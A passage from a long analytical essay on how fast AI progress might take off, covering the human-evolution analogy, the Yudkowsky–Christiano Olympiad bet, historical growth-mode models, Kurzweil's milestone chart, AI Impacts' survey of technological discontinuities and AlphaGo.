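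Pope argues that AI training has no comparable waste. Developers put most of their computation into a single large model, rather than running billions of steps of learning, deleting the results and then making one small change to the design. They train each new model from scratch, but with far more computation than the last. If each model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used only about 11 percent as much as the newest, so saving everything they learned would not produce a leap like the human one. Pope concludes that human evolution should play no part in forecasts of AI. He still thinks a fast takeoff is possible if AI systems speed up AI research or gather their own training data, but he expects a smaller relative jump than culture gave humans.

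Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, disputes this history in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*. Animals had several ways to pass on what they learned or built. Parents teach their young, and beavers leave dams behind. About 10 percent of neurons in two regions of the monkey brain respond both when a monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action, which could help it imitate. If animals could gain so much from these channels, it is odd that they went so long without doing so.

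Kulveit suggests that the decisive event may have been the start of cultural evolution, when ideas began to spread from brain to brain faster than they died out. That would be another threshold at one, and crossing it would have begun a second search for useful practices, much faster than genetic evolution. A reader objected that animals without language have no way to pass on much general knowledge. Kulveit replied that language is the kind of innovation that could appear abruptly. His main point is that we don't know what caused the human leap, and Pope's conclusion requires knowing it.

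Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, makes an argument that would hold even if Pope were right about our ancestors. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he argues that knowledge grows only if people produce and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on those. Pope explains only the sharing. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. The public AI models of early 2025 could not do this to any significant degree. They could spot a mistake during a conversation, but the correction did not change what they knew in the next one. Kulveit had noticed the same thing about GPT-4. AI therefore did have a bottleneck somewhat like the one Pope ascribes to animals, and removing it could lead to rapid progress.

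The size of the jump this would cause is less clear. Early humans had almost no knowledge to build on when culture began, whereas AI models start with much of what people have written. Byrnes also expects progress to be easiest in fields with an automatic check, such as formal mathematics, where a computer can confirm a proof. When he wrote, developers were already building AI systems that searched for proofs and used such checks to improve. Law and military strategy have no such check, so an AI would need what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of which ideas are plausible and fit together.

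### Testing the steps

The first step, that ape and human brains differ modestly, depends on how one compares them. The increase in neurons from chimpanzees to humans was proportionally smaller than the increase from macaques to chimpanzees, but much larger in absolute number. The step holds if equal ratios count as equal changes, as Yudkowsky and Soares assume when they compare the growth of brains with that of AI models.

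The second step works only if intelligence means power over the environment. Toddlers and chimpanzees did equally well on tests of physical reasoning, so those tests show no difference to explain. Power over the environment also belongs to groups, and humans gained most of it after their brains had stopped growing. It is therefore misleading to treat the difference between two brains as the only cause of the difference between two civilisations.

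The third step works only if the intermediate species are left out, at least if "a small change" means a single improvement. Fossils record many small increases in brain size over millions of years, with long periods in which simple stone tools changed little. No known increase by itself turned an ape-like animal into one that built cities. Language, or some other ability that fossils and tools don't show, could still have changed suddenly, but that is a guess and can't be used as a premise.

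A weaker version of the argument holds even if humans rose gradually. A brain three or four times as large, together with culture, eventually gave humans vastly more power. AI developers could cover a similar range quickly, since a fourfold increase in size took about nine months at the average pace between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Progress could therefore be very fast without departing from its trend. AI Impacts doubts that size alone would cause a jump, because developers who could gain so much from extra hardware would already be using a great deal of it. A jump would require the extra hardware to become suddenly available or suddenly more effective.

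Christiano and Pope both dispute the fourth step, which applies these conclusions to AI. If either is right about why humans rose so quickly, the step fails for that cause. Even then, AI systems that build better AI systems could produce runaway growth, as nuclear reactions can, regardless of how humans evolved. AI Impacts objects that feedback loops are common but rarely become strong enough to dominate, so anyone who expects one to do so here needs specific evidence about AI. Christiano persuaded Alexander not to give the chimpanzee example much weight. Alexander suggests that Yudkowsky, who prefers to reason about mechanisms instead of analogies, should stop relying on it.

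### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a forecast that would test their views before AI became very powerful. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest where the world's best secondary-school students attempt six hard problems over two days. Under the terms Christiano set out in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest could earn a gold medal under the same time limits in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16. Christiano also gave less than a 4 percent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky gave no number.

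The stake was credit as a forecaster. Yudkowsky had given a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so a gold would double the odds in Yudkowsky's favour, which is one bit of evidence. Without a gold, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92 percent for that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes Alexander Wei of OpenAI as saying that the model worked in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The bet's deadline was somewhat unclear because Yudkowsky had once spoken of the end of 2025. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold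 on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he hoped that only an AI built before the contest would count. The market resolved to yes and, according to a comment under the original bet, Christiano confirmed the result.

Yudkowsky won, though both men had thought a gold medal unlikely, and neither forecast depended on how apes became human. Christiano had planned to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent if he lost, because that would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort and less on smooth growth in the size of models. But he had also warned that the bet would settle little about trends or the nature of intelligence. Few people had worked on proving theorems by machine, so there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and the field mattered little to the economy. The gold came sooner than Christiano expected, but an AI system had reached the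 silver standard a year earlier, in 2024, and a silver medal would not have surprised him.

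## Growth eras and timelines of milestones

Yudkowsky and Christiano had almost no trend to extrapolate when they bet on the Mathematical Olympiad. The human economy has a far longer record, at least nominally, and several people have used it to place evolution, history and AI on one curve. If growth has sped up before, such a curve might show when it will speed up again and by how much.

### Hanson's growth modes

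*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) models world product, the value of everything people produce, over two million years. Hanson used 54 estimates, most of them by economic historian Brad De Long. Nobody recorded output for most of that time. Because people lived near subsistence for much of it, De Long inferred output from population. For the oldest dates, Hanson substituted newer population estimates of about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC.

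Hanson treats history as a sequence of modes, or eras, in each of which output doubles at a constant interval. A new mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy, like a few farmers among many foragers, and eventually outgrows it. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, then

total output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the two add up. A large value of a makes the transition sudden, and a value near zero makes it slow. The best-fitting value was 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry. Hanson's explanation is that farming competed with foraging for land and labour, while farming and industry complemented each other.

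He placed one more era before these, the growth of the largest animal brains. Since the Cambrian, the mass of the largest animal has doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size about every 50 million. Together, these rates mean the largest brain has doubled in size every 34 million years.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed relative to the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | – |
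| Foraging | 224,000 years | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

The forecast assumes that the next era will speed up by a similar ratio. Dividing 6.3 years by 152, 246 and 144 gives doubling times of 15, 9 and 16 days.

Hanson dated the change by assuming that the industrial era would last as many doublings as an earlier era. The foraging and farming eras each lasted eight or nine doublings, which would put the end of the industrial era in 1996 or 1976. The brain era lasted 16, which would put it in 2072. Another way of counting doublings gave 2067, 2075 and 2120.

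He also refitted the model to data up to 1900. The refitted model predicted a 22-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, when the actual rise was 37-fold. The industrial doubling time was almost the same, at 6.4 years, but the date at which industry would overtake farming moved from 2020 to 2060.

### How much three ratios can support

Hanson acknowledges that brain size does not translate directly into output. Dropping the brain era barely changes the forecast, which becomes 9 or 16 days, but the forecast then deserves much less confidence. If the logarithms of the ratios are random draws from one bell curve, a standard 95 percent prediction interval for the next doubling time runs from three days to eight weeks with three ratios. With two, it runs from about 50 minutes to 12 years, which includes the possibility of no speed-up. Most of the forecast's apparent precision therefore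 comes from the brain era, which had no economy.

The projection also depends on how history is divided into eras. Foraging and farming together had about 16.5 doublings in two million years, or one every 121,000 years. If they count as a single pre-industrial era, output doubled 19,000 times as fast in the industrial era. Another speedup of that size would make output double every three hours in the next era.

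Someone could also split an era. Hanson tried a version that adds the modes together (a = 1), and it fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7. It needed an extra mode between farming and industry with a doubling time of 58 years, and its industrial mode had a doubling time of 15 years.

| Eras counted | Speed-ups | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Brains, foraging, farming, industry | 152, 246, 144 | 9 to 16 days |
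| The same without brains | 246, 144 | 9 or 16 days |
| Foraging and farming merged, without brains | 19,000 | 3 hours |
| Brains, foraging, farming, industry in two stages | 148, 267, 15, 3.9 | 20 days to 4 years |

Hanson's forecasts varied for similar reasons. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) estimated that the next doubling time would be between one month and four years. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), published the same month, used a different model, based on the supply of investment, and estimated that the shift to fast growth was about a century and a half away.

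Growth rates changed enormously in two past economic transitions, so it would be rash to assume that today's rate is permanent. Two cases are too few to estimate the size or date of a third transition.

### One accelerating curve

The alternative is to drop the eras and fit one curve on which growth speeds up all the time. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, did this for world output since 10,000 BC. Leaving out depreciation and random shocks, his model is

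growth rate = s × Yᴮ

where Y is output and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is constant. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster. Economists have a ready explanation for this, which is that an idea can benefit everyone at once, and a larger economy can support more people who have ideas.

Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and the next doubling takes 68 percent as long. If one doubling takes 100 years, the following ones take 68, 47, 32 and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 315 years. Such a curve, called hyperbolic, reaches infinity on a definite date. Roodman's median estimate of that date is 2047, and other versions of the data give estimates from 2041 to 2060.

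He does not expect output to become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could either boom, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. In one of his simulations, production uses up natural resources, and output falls to zero just as it seems about to explode.

Hyperbolic growth curves have been poor at predicting dates. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues projected that world population would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Women now have on average about half as many children as in the early 1950s, and population growth has slowed. The best hyperbola Hanson could fit to his data reached infinity in 2004. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* gives a curve that accounts for 99.86 percent of the variation in world output from the year 1 to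 1973, but it reaches infinity in July 2005.

Recent growth has been slower than either Roodman's curve or Hanson's model of separate eras implies. A smooth curve with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of 6.5 percent a year in 2019 and a doubling in the next nine years. In Hanson's preferred model, farming and industry contribute equally in 2020, so growth should be the average of their rates, which means a doubling about every 12.5 years. The most recent doubling Roodman reports took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. He also found that growth during the early industrial revolution was faster than his model predicted, as someone who believes in separate eras would expect.

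### Data too poor to decide

A forecast based on a single growth curve takes acceleration as normal and the steady growth of recent decades as the exception, while one based on separate eras takes steady growth as normal and breaks as rare. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) raises a third possibility, that the industrial revolution was a one-off change that implies nothing about whether another will occur.

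Ben Garfinkel's main finding is that the early data are not good enough to distinguish these accounts. A widely used population series, compiled by the economist Michael Kremer, appears to take its figures for 10,000 to 400 BC from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. When Garfinkel fitted the series up to 1700, the effect of population size on growth could have been anywhere from slightly negative to about as strong as Roodman's estimate. That range includes no effect, which would mean constant growth, though he adds that data this bad cannot establish constant growth either.

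Replying to Garfinkel, Christiano showed how much the evidence for a speed-up in growth depends on the population estimate for the year 1. If population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low, and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same rate would have multiplied it by only about 100 over the previous 10,000 years. That is believable, so the evidence of a speed-up disappears. Roodman cites a margin of error of 75 percent for the population in the year 1.

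The evidence for the foraging era's growth rate is even weaker. Roodman noticed that Hanson's figure of half a million people in 750,000 BC probably comes from an arithmetic error. The source multiplied an inhabited area by a population density, and the correct product is 9.65 million. Roodman's own figures imply about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, so with the corrected number the population would have shrunk by more than half over a period in which it supposedly doubled every 224,000 years. The older estimates that Roodman used instead do give a doubling about every 200,000 years, but he describes all figures from before 10,000 BC as especially uncertain.

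Archaeologists can also estimate past populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains. But older remains are more likely to have decayed, and *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers* notes that correcting for this lowers the estimated growth rate.

Christiano agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are nearly useless, but still preferred continuous acceleration. A model with three exponentials has more adjustable parameters, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. He also thinks it fits badly after 1500, when the data are best. Garfinkel answered that foragers, farmers and industrial societies grew for such different reasons that a few distinct eras would not be surprising. Foragers cannot accumulate much capital, for example, and pre-industrial farmers depended on muscle and plants for energy. He thinks the growth after 1500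 is also a poor guide, because it owed a lot to the one-off arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas.

They disagree more about the past than about the future. Christiano's forecast from history alone is "maybe, maybe not". Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes a similar position, in which past accelerations justify giving some probability to another one, even without trusting any particular curve. Data of this quality cannot support a stronger conclusion.

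### The doubling test on past transitions

Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. The test can also be applied to Hanson's eras with longer intervals. The calculations below use the version in which the modes are added together.

When farming spread, the first doubling of output within 2,000 years followed 8,000 years in which output had grown by only 36 percent. The transition was therefore abrupt, as Kokotajlo also found in the historical estimates. Industry is a borderline case. The first doubling within 150 years followed 600 years in which output had grown by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. Growth came this close to the threshold because farming economies were already growing by about 60 percent every six centuries. The industrial revolution passes the test in the estimates that Kokotajlo used.

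Suppose that in a future transition, a new sector adds its output to an economy growing by 3 percent a year. The takeoff counts as slow if the sector takes more than about seven months to double. Hanson's forecast doubling times of days or weeks would mean a fast takeoff. He gets slow takeoffs, with doubling times of one year and four years, only when he splits industry into two stages. Christiano considers an automated sector that doubles every one or two years. By the time it made up a tenth of the economy, it would add about five percentage points to yearly growth, so people would see the change coming in the economic figures.

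### Kurzweil's chart of milestones

Estimates of output go back only as far as humans do. *The Singularity Is Near*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), instead plots major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten. The points lie close to a straight line, with billions of years between the earliest events, thousands of years between agriculture and the wheel, and decades between the telephone and the computer.

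The chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the journalist Kevin Drum extended the line to the present and found that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. The writer Kevin Kelly objected in The Technium that the explosion on such a chart always seems to be happening "just about now", whenever someone draws it. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that nobody can validly extend the line, and said its only purpose is to show that change has accelerated.

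But a list of events can produce the same line even when nothing has accelerated. Suppose people have made exactly one major invention every ten years for 10,000 years, 1,000 in all, and a historian who knows recent times best picks seven of them.

| Invention chosen | Years until the next one chosen | Inventions this entry stands for |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years ago | 7,000 | 700 |
| 3,000 years ago | 2,000 | 200 |
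| 1,000 years ago | 700 | 70 |
| 300 years ago | 200 | 20 |
| 100 years ago | 70 | 7 |
| 30 years ago | 20 | 2 |
| 10 years ago | – | 1 |

Each gap is about 70 percent of the time since the earlier invention, so on Kurzweil's axes the points form an almost perfectly straight rising line. If the historian had plotted all 1,000 inventions, every gap would have been ten years and the line would have been flat. The first entry groups 700 inventions together as something like "the age of stone", while the later entries each cover only a few. Extending the line to ten days ago gives a gap of seven days, which matches the weekly inventions that Drum found, even though the actual rate in this example is one invention every ten years.

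Critics made this complaint about Kurzweil's choice of milestones. Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asks whether such trends merely link arbitrary milestones. World of Weird Things' *Ray Kurzweil’s exponential mythology* (2009) points out that his chart includes the wheel and the personal computer but not aeroplanes, nuclear weapons or the Moon landings.

### Fifteen lists that agree

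Kurzweil responded that other people's lists show the same pattern. He plotted 15 of them together, including lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and the points again clustered around a rising line. This is a good answer to the charge that he picked events to suit his theory, but it does not address a bias towards recent events that all the compilers share. They all lived in the twentieth century, knew more about recent events and wrote for readers who cared more about them.

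Two of the 15 lists show how large this bias can be. The list by Phillip Tobias, an anthropologist who studied early humans, has ten events between 2.8 and 1.2 million years ago, including the first *Homo habilis* fossils and the movement of hominins from Africa to Asia. A more general list by the physicist Theodore Modis has one event in the same period, the first stone tools. The gaps in Tobias's list are mostly between 100,000 and 400,000 years, while the gap after Modis's event is 1.6 million years.

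The lists are also less independent than they look. In *The Singularity Myth*, an essay reproduced by Reconcilosophy (2018), Modis writes that all the data for the charts in Kurzweil's first chapter came from two of Modis's own articles. Modis had instead concluded from this data that change follows an S-shaped curve and is now near its fastest, so major milestones will soon start to come further apart. Kurzweil's curve and Modis's rise similarly up to the present, which makes it hard to choose between them using past milestones.

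Modis also objects to R², which Kurzweil gives as evidence of a good fit. R² is the square of the correlation between two sets of numbers, and a correlation measures only whether they rise and fall together. The series 1, 2, 3 and 100, 200, 300 have an R² of 1, although the second is a hundred times as large. Instead, Modis recommends adding up the squared distances between the points and the line.

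Anyone compiling a list of milestones has a lot of freedom in how to group even recent events. Modis's own list puts electricity, radio, the car and the aeroplane in one entry, about a century ago, and the transistor, nuclear energy and the structure of DNA in another. Listing them separately would make the twentieth century look several times as eventful. Estimates of world output avoid this problem because nobody has to decide which doublings are important enough to count. These estimates contain errors, but they put the doubling time at hundreds of thousands of years for foragers and about two decades today, a difference far too large for any plausible error in the data to explain.

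## How often past technologies jumped, and which ones to count

A list of milestones shows when inventions appeared, but not how far each was ahead of what came before. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about this, and each can name inventions that fit his view. A base rate would be better evidence than a few favourite examples, but finding one requires measuring how each of many technologies improved and counting the jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) reports a multi-year attempt to do this.

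### Turning a jump into years of progress

The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracted the time that had really passed:

jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past rate − years since the last value

Suppose a measure stands at 600 units and has been growing by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. At the previous rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years, so the jump is 95 years. If the machine had appeared after 100 years without any progress, the jump would be zero, even though people would have found it very sudden. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the values.

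A jump of at least 10 years counts as moderate and one of at least 100 years as large. A sparse or erratic record can produce a large figure by accident, so a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly broke an established trend, and called those that did robust. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers assumed a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data very clearly followed something else. If progress sped up, they accepted the faster rate as the new trend only after two surprising points in a row.

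### Ten large jumps

The researchers examined 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 (32 percent) had at least one that was large and robust. Ten events produced all of these large, robust jumps.

| Event | Year | What jumped | Years of progress gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, a steamship | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
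| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, a German artillery piece | 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
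| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a superconductor | 1987 | Warmest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

AI Impacts treats its figures, including the 32 percent, as a loose upper bound on how often technologies in general jump, because its researchers were looking for jumps. They asked the public for examples, offered a reward, and searched for images of graphs with abrupt rises. They could still have missed some jumps in trends that they followed for only a short time. The number of trends is also somewhat arbitrary. Three of the 38 measure speed across the Atlantic, and these account for four of the ten events.

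Even in this selected group, a trend had on average only about a 0.1 percent chance per year of a large, robust jump, and such jumps made up 14 percent of its total progress. The yearly figure matters for AI because people want to know about the next few years. Scott Alexander similarly argues in Astral Codex Ten that a traveller on a gently sloping plateau who had passed three cliffs in the last thousand miles would still want quite a bit of evidence before believing that a bigger one lies just a mile ahead.

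### What jumped and what did not

Nuclear weapons produced the largest jump in the table. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that explosives took about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. Early nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Using these rounded figures, the jump equals about 5,600 years of progress on an exponential trend, not far from the published 7,000, and about three million years on a linear trend.

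But armies also care about cost, and AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar, though the evidence is weak. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for improvements and there are many small ones to find.

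Yudkowsky's nuclear analogy for AI is about chain reactions. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) points out that chain reactions have nothing to do with the 7,000-year jump. The jump came from replacing chemical explosives with nuclear ones, and would be just as large if chain reactions started gradually.

The size of the telegraph's jump depends on the length of the message. In 1858 the fastest ships took about nine days to cross the Atlantic. The first cable carried 98 words in 16 hours, so a 25-word message would have taken about four hours. For a message that short, the cable was a jump equal to two thousand years of progress, but anything longer than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship.

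Some jumps occur because a technology has to cross a threshold before it enters the record. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they lacked the range to cross the Atlantic nonstop until 1919. The first to do so was about four times as fast as the best liners, so years of gradual improvement entered the transatlantic speed record at once. Grace thinks people could have predicted the similar jump that missiles produced. Rocket speeds were improving faster than aeroplane speeds, and a missile that is unpowered for most of its flight has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, compared with the aeroplane record of 288 knots.

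Only two of the trends were about AI. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of more than ten years in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump was four years, in 2008. An earlier estimate by the same group gave a jump of slightly more than five years in 2007, presumably for the same improvement. The other trend was the error rate in the image recognition contest that a neural network won in 2012. It showed no ten-year jump either, but the researchers had only two earlier years for comparison.

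The frequency of jumps varied greatly with the kind of measure. The table below counts all large jumps, including those that were not robust.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Trends with a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as the size of a ship | 16 | 11 (69%) |
| A technical feature, such as the brightness of a light source | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| How well a product does its main job, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 0 |
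| Everything else | 8 | 1 (13%) |

This pattern supports Christiano, who expects smooth progress in whatever developers are trying hardest to improve. Forecasts of how useful AI will be should arguably use the third row, and forecasts of the largest model's size should use the first. But six trends is a very small sample, and jumps in the size of ships or buildings are easy to find because their sizes are well recorded.

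If AI does jump, the collection gives some reason to expect fast progress afterwards. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of growth, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Pyramids are a partial exception. Egyptians broke the height record five times in about a century, but then nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years.

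### The *Great Eastern* and the choice of curve

The *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship designed by the British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, had a tonnage of 22,990 by the standard measure of the time, which was calculated from length and width. The Royal Navy's largest ship of the line in 1852 had a tonnage of 3,759. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) uses the navy's ships as a stand-in for all earlier ships, because the largest civilian ship of 1855 was only slightly bigger. The table adds two calculations from the same data, using only the navy's records of 1804 and 1852.

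| Trend in earlier ships | Years of progress gained |
|---|---|
| Straight line, 1804 to 1852 | 745 |
| Exponential, published estimate | 416 |
| Exponential, 1804 to 1852 | 213 |
| Hyperbola, published estimate | 11 |

Using weight instead of tonnage, the published estimates are 407 years for the exponential and 13 for the hyperbola.

The hyperbola gives such a small jump because it reaches infinity in about 1869. It predicts a ship of any size by that year, so no ship launched in 1858 could be more than 11 years early. It also removes every jump of ten years or more from the navy's own record, which has 11 of them in tonnage under the usual assumptions. The hyperbola fits the earlier ships well, but ships did not become infinitely large in 1869. The same problem affects recent AI data, for which *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found curves that match over the past but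 diverge strongly in the future.

Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* measures a jump by counting the years until the new record is broken, which avoids fitting a curve. The *Great Eastern* was 211 metres long, and no ship was longer until 1899, a jump of 41 years. This method is simple, but it gives an answer only after the record is broken, so it doesn't help anyone judge a surprising new AI system.

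Sempere also studied record times for travelling around the world. The 1931 aeroplane record was 11 years ahead of the trend if progress is measured in days saved, but 40.5 years ahead if each halving of the time counts as equal progress. By the same two measures, Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit was 1 year and 27.5 years ahead.

Whichever curve is right, the *Great Eastern* was a commercial failure. It never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years before its owners sold it to lay telegraph cables. Brunel's ship was far above the trend in size but no more useful for its intended job.

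### First appearances and fast-moving fields

Calculating a past rate takes at least two earlier points, so AI Impacts never counts the first two points in a record as jumps. This rule excludes trivial cases such as a new brand of scooter, but it also excludes some of the AI events that worry people most, such as the first system that can design a new weapon or run a research project alone. Such a system has no predecessors on a measure that covers only what AI can do, so it cannot count as a jump there.

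The first AI to complete a research project alone could count as a jump under a broader measure. The first transatlantic telegraph appears in the table because the researchers measured the speed of messages, which has a history going back to Columbus. They would have excluded it if they had measured the speed of transatlantic telegraphy. Similarly, someone could measure the cost of a research project, whether people or machines do the work. The AI's project would then be a jump only if it cost far less than the trend predicted.

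Measuring jumps in years also makes them harder to find in fast-moving fields. At the navy's long-run growth of about 0.4 percent a year, a ship only 4 or 5 percent larger than the last would be ten years ahead of trend. The computation used to train leading AI models has grown by a factor of about 3.6 a year. A company that used 10,000 times as much as the previous record would be about seven years ahead, too little to count as even a moderate jump. To reach ten years, it would need about 370,000 times as much. The absence of ten-year jumps in AI is therefore weak evidence that AI progress has been gradual in any sense that matters to people who have to respond to it.

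### A broader and rougher survey

Nuño Sempere later tried to reduce the bias towards abrupt cases by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose compilers were presumably not thinking about jumps. He read about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 50 technologies (24 percent) had a discontinuity that seemed big.

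Because these were quick judgments, Sempere guessed that a more careful study would find only a third of the 12 to be large and robust. That would be 4 in 50, or 8 percent, compared with 32 percent in the AI Impacts collection. This guess has some support. Of the eight technologies in both studies, Sempere had classed seven as plausibly big jumps, but AI Impacts found jumps in only three.

Sempere also thought that the requirement for robustness excludes real jumps with poor data, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press. AI Impacts did not count this fall partly because prices seem to have fallen by a similar amount not long before, when paper replaced parchment. Whether printing caused a jump therefore depends on how much weight to give a few uncertain prices.

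Sempere raised the estimate for AI to about 30 percent, and put the chance of a jump at perhaps 2 percent a year if AI is a technology that jumps at all. The increase came from general forecasting experience and specific knowledge of AI, including the possibility that GPT-3 had been a jump, rather than from the survey. The final figure is nearly four times the base rate, so most of it comes from beliefs about AI itself.

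### AlphaGo

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui five games to none. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) called this a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away". In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Yudkowsky treats AlphaGo as a clear case of sudden progress.

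The size of the jump depends on which years set the trend. *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, which Brundage wrote just before the match against Lee, cites a 2011 forecast by Hiroshi Yamashita, who extrapolated the progress of Go programs and predicted that they would overtake the best human players in four years. He was wrong by only about one year. But progress slowed after his forecast. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom noted that programs had recently been improving by about one rank a year and suggested that they might beat the world champion in about a decade. By that estimate, AlphaGo was about eight years early, which is still too little to count as a moderate jump under the ten-year rule.

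The jump also shrinks after adjusting for resources. AlphaGo's largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program was known to have used. With 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, it was only slightly better than its strongest rivals. DeepMind also had a team of 15 to 20 people, while a competing project at Facebook had one or two. Brundage concludes that AlphaGo was impressive but not clearly ahead of what one would expect from that much hardware and effort.

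This adjustment is right for judging how much better the algorithms were, but less helpful for predicting how much warning people will get, because another company could also put far more resources into a problem than anyone had before.

Whether AlphaGo counts as a jump also depends on whose experience is considered. DeepMind's staff may have seen a series of small improvements, while other people saw a single result. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* raises the questions of how good DeepMind's second-best design was and how many designs it tried. The answers would help show whether progress was gradual inside the company. Outsiders had also adjusted by the time of the match against Lee, when the forecasting sites Metaculus and Good Judgment Open both gave AlphaGo about a 65 percent chance of winning.

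The count of jumps also depends on whether we measure the technology or its results. Issawiki quotes an argument that AlphaGo broke the trend in playing strength even though earlier systems had used most of its techniques. In a comment quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objects to dismissing AlphaGo as the continuation of a line drawn through the ratings of earlier programs that relied on Monte Carlo tree search. This method evaluates moves by sampling possible continuations of the game. Gwern says that progress with it had stalled, and that programs using it alone still could not approach human champions in 2021. The trend continued only because someone found a new method, which the earlier ratings did not guarantee.

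In a September 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said he thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of AlphaGo's jump, and asked whether Yudkowsky would expect neural networks to produce a noticeable jump on a graph of chess programs. Christiano explains jumps like AlphaGo's by saying that too few people were working on AI to make the intermediate advances. He expects far fewer such jumps once companies invest trillions of dollars. That prediction depends on how broadly one defines a field, because AI as a whole can attract enormous investment while only a handful of people work on the problem where the next jump occurs.

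### Reference class tennis

AlphaGo is one of many examples people use in reference class tennis, the exchange of rival analogies. In one of Alexander's examples, one side argues that AI progress will be slow because AI is an invention, and computers took decades to become useful. The other side replies that the nuclear bomb was also an invention, and it went from impossible to destroying cities in a day.

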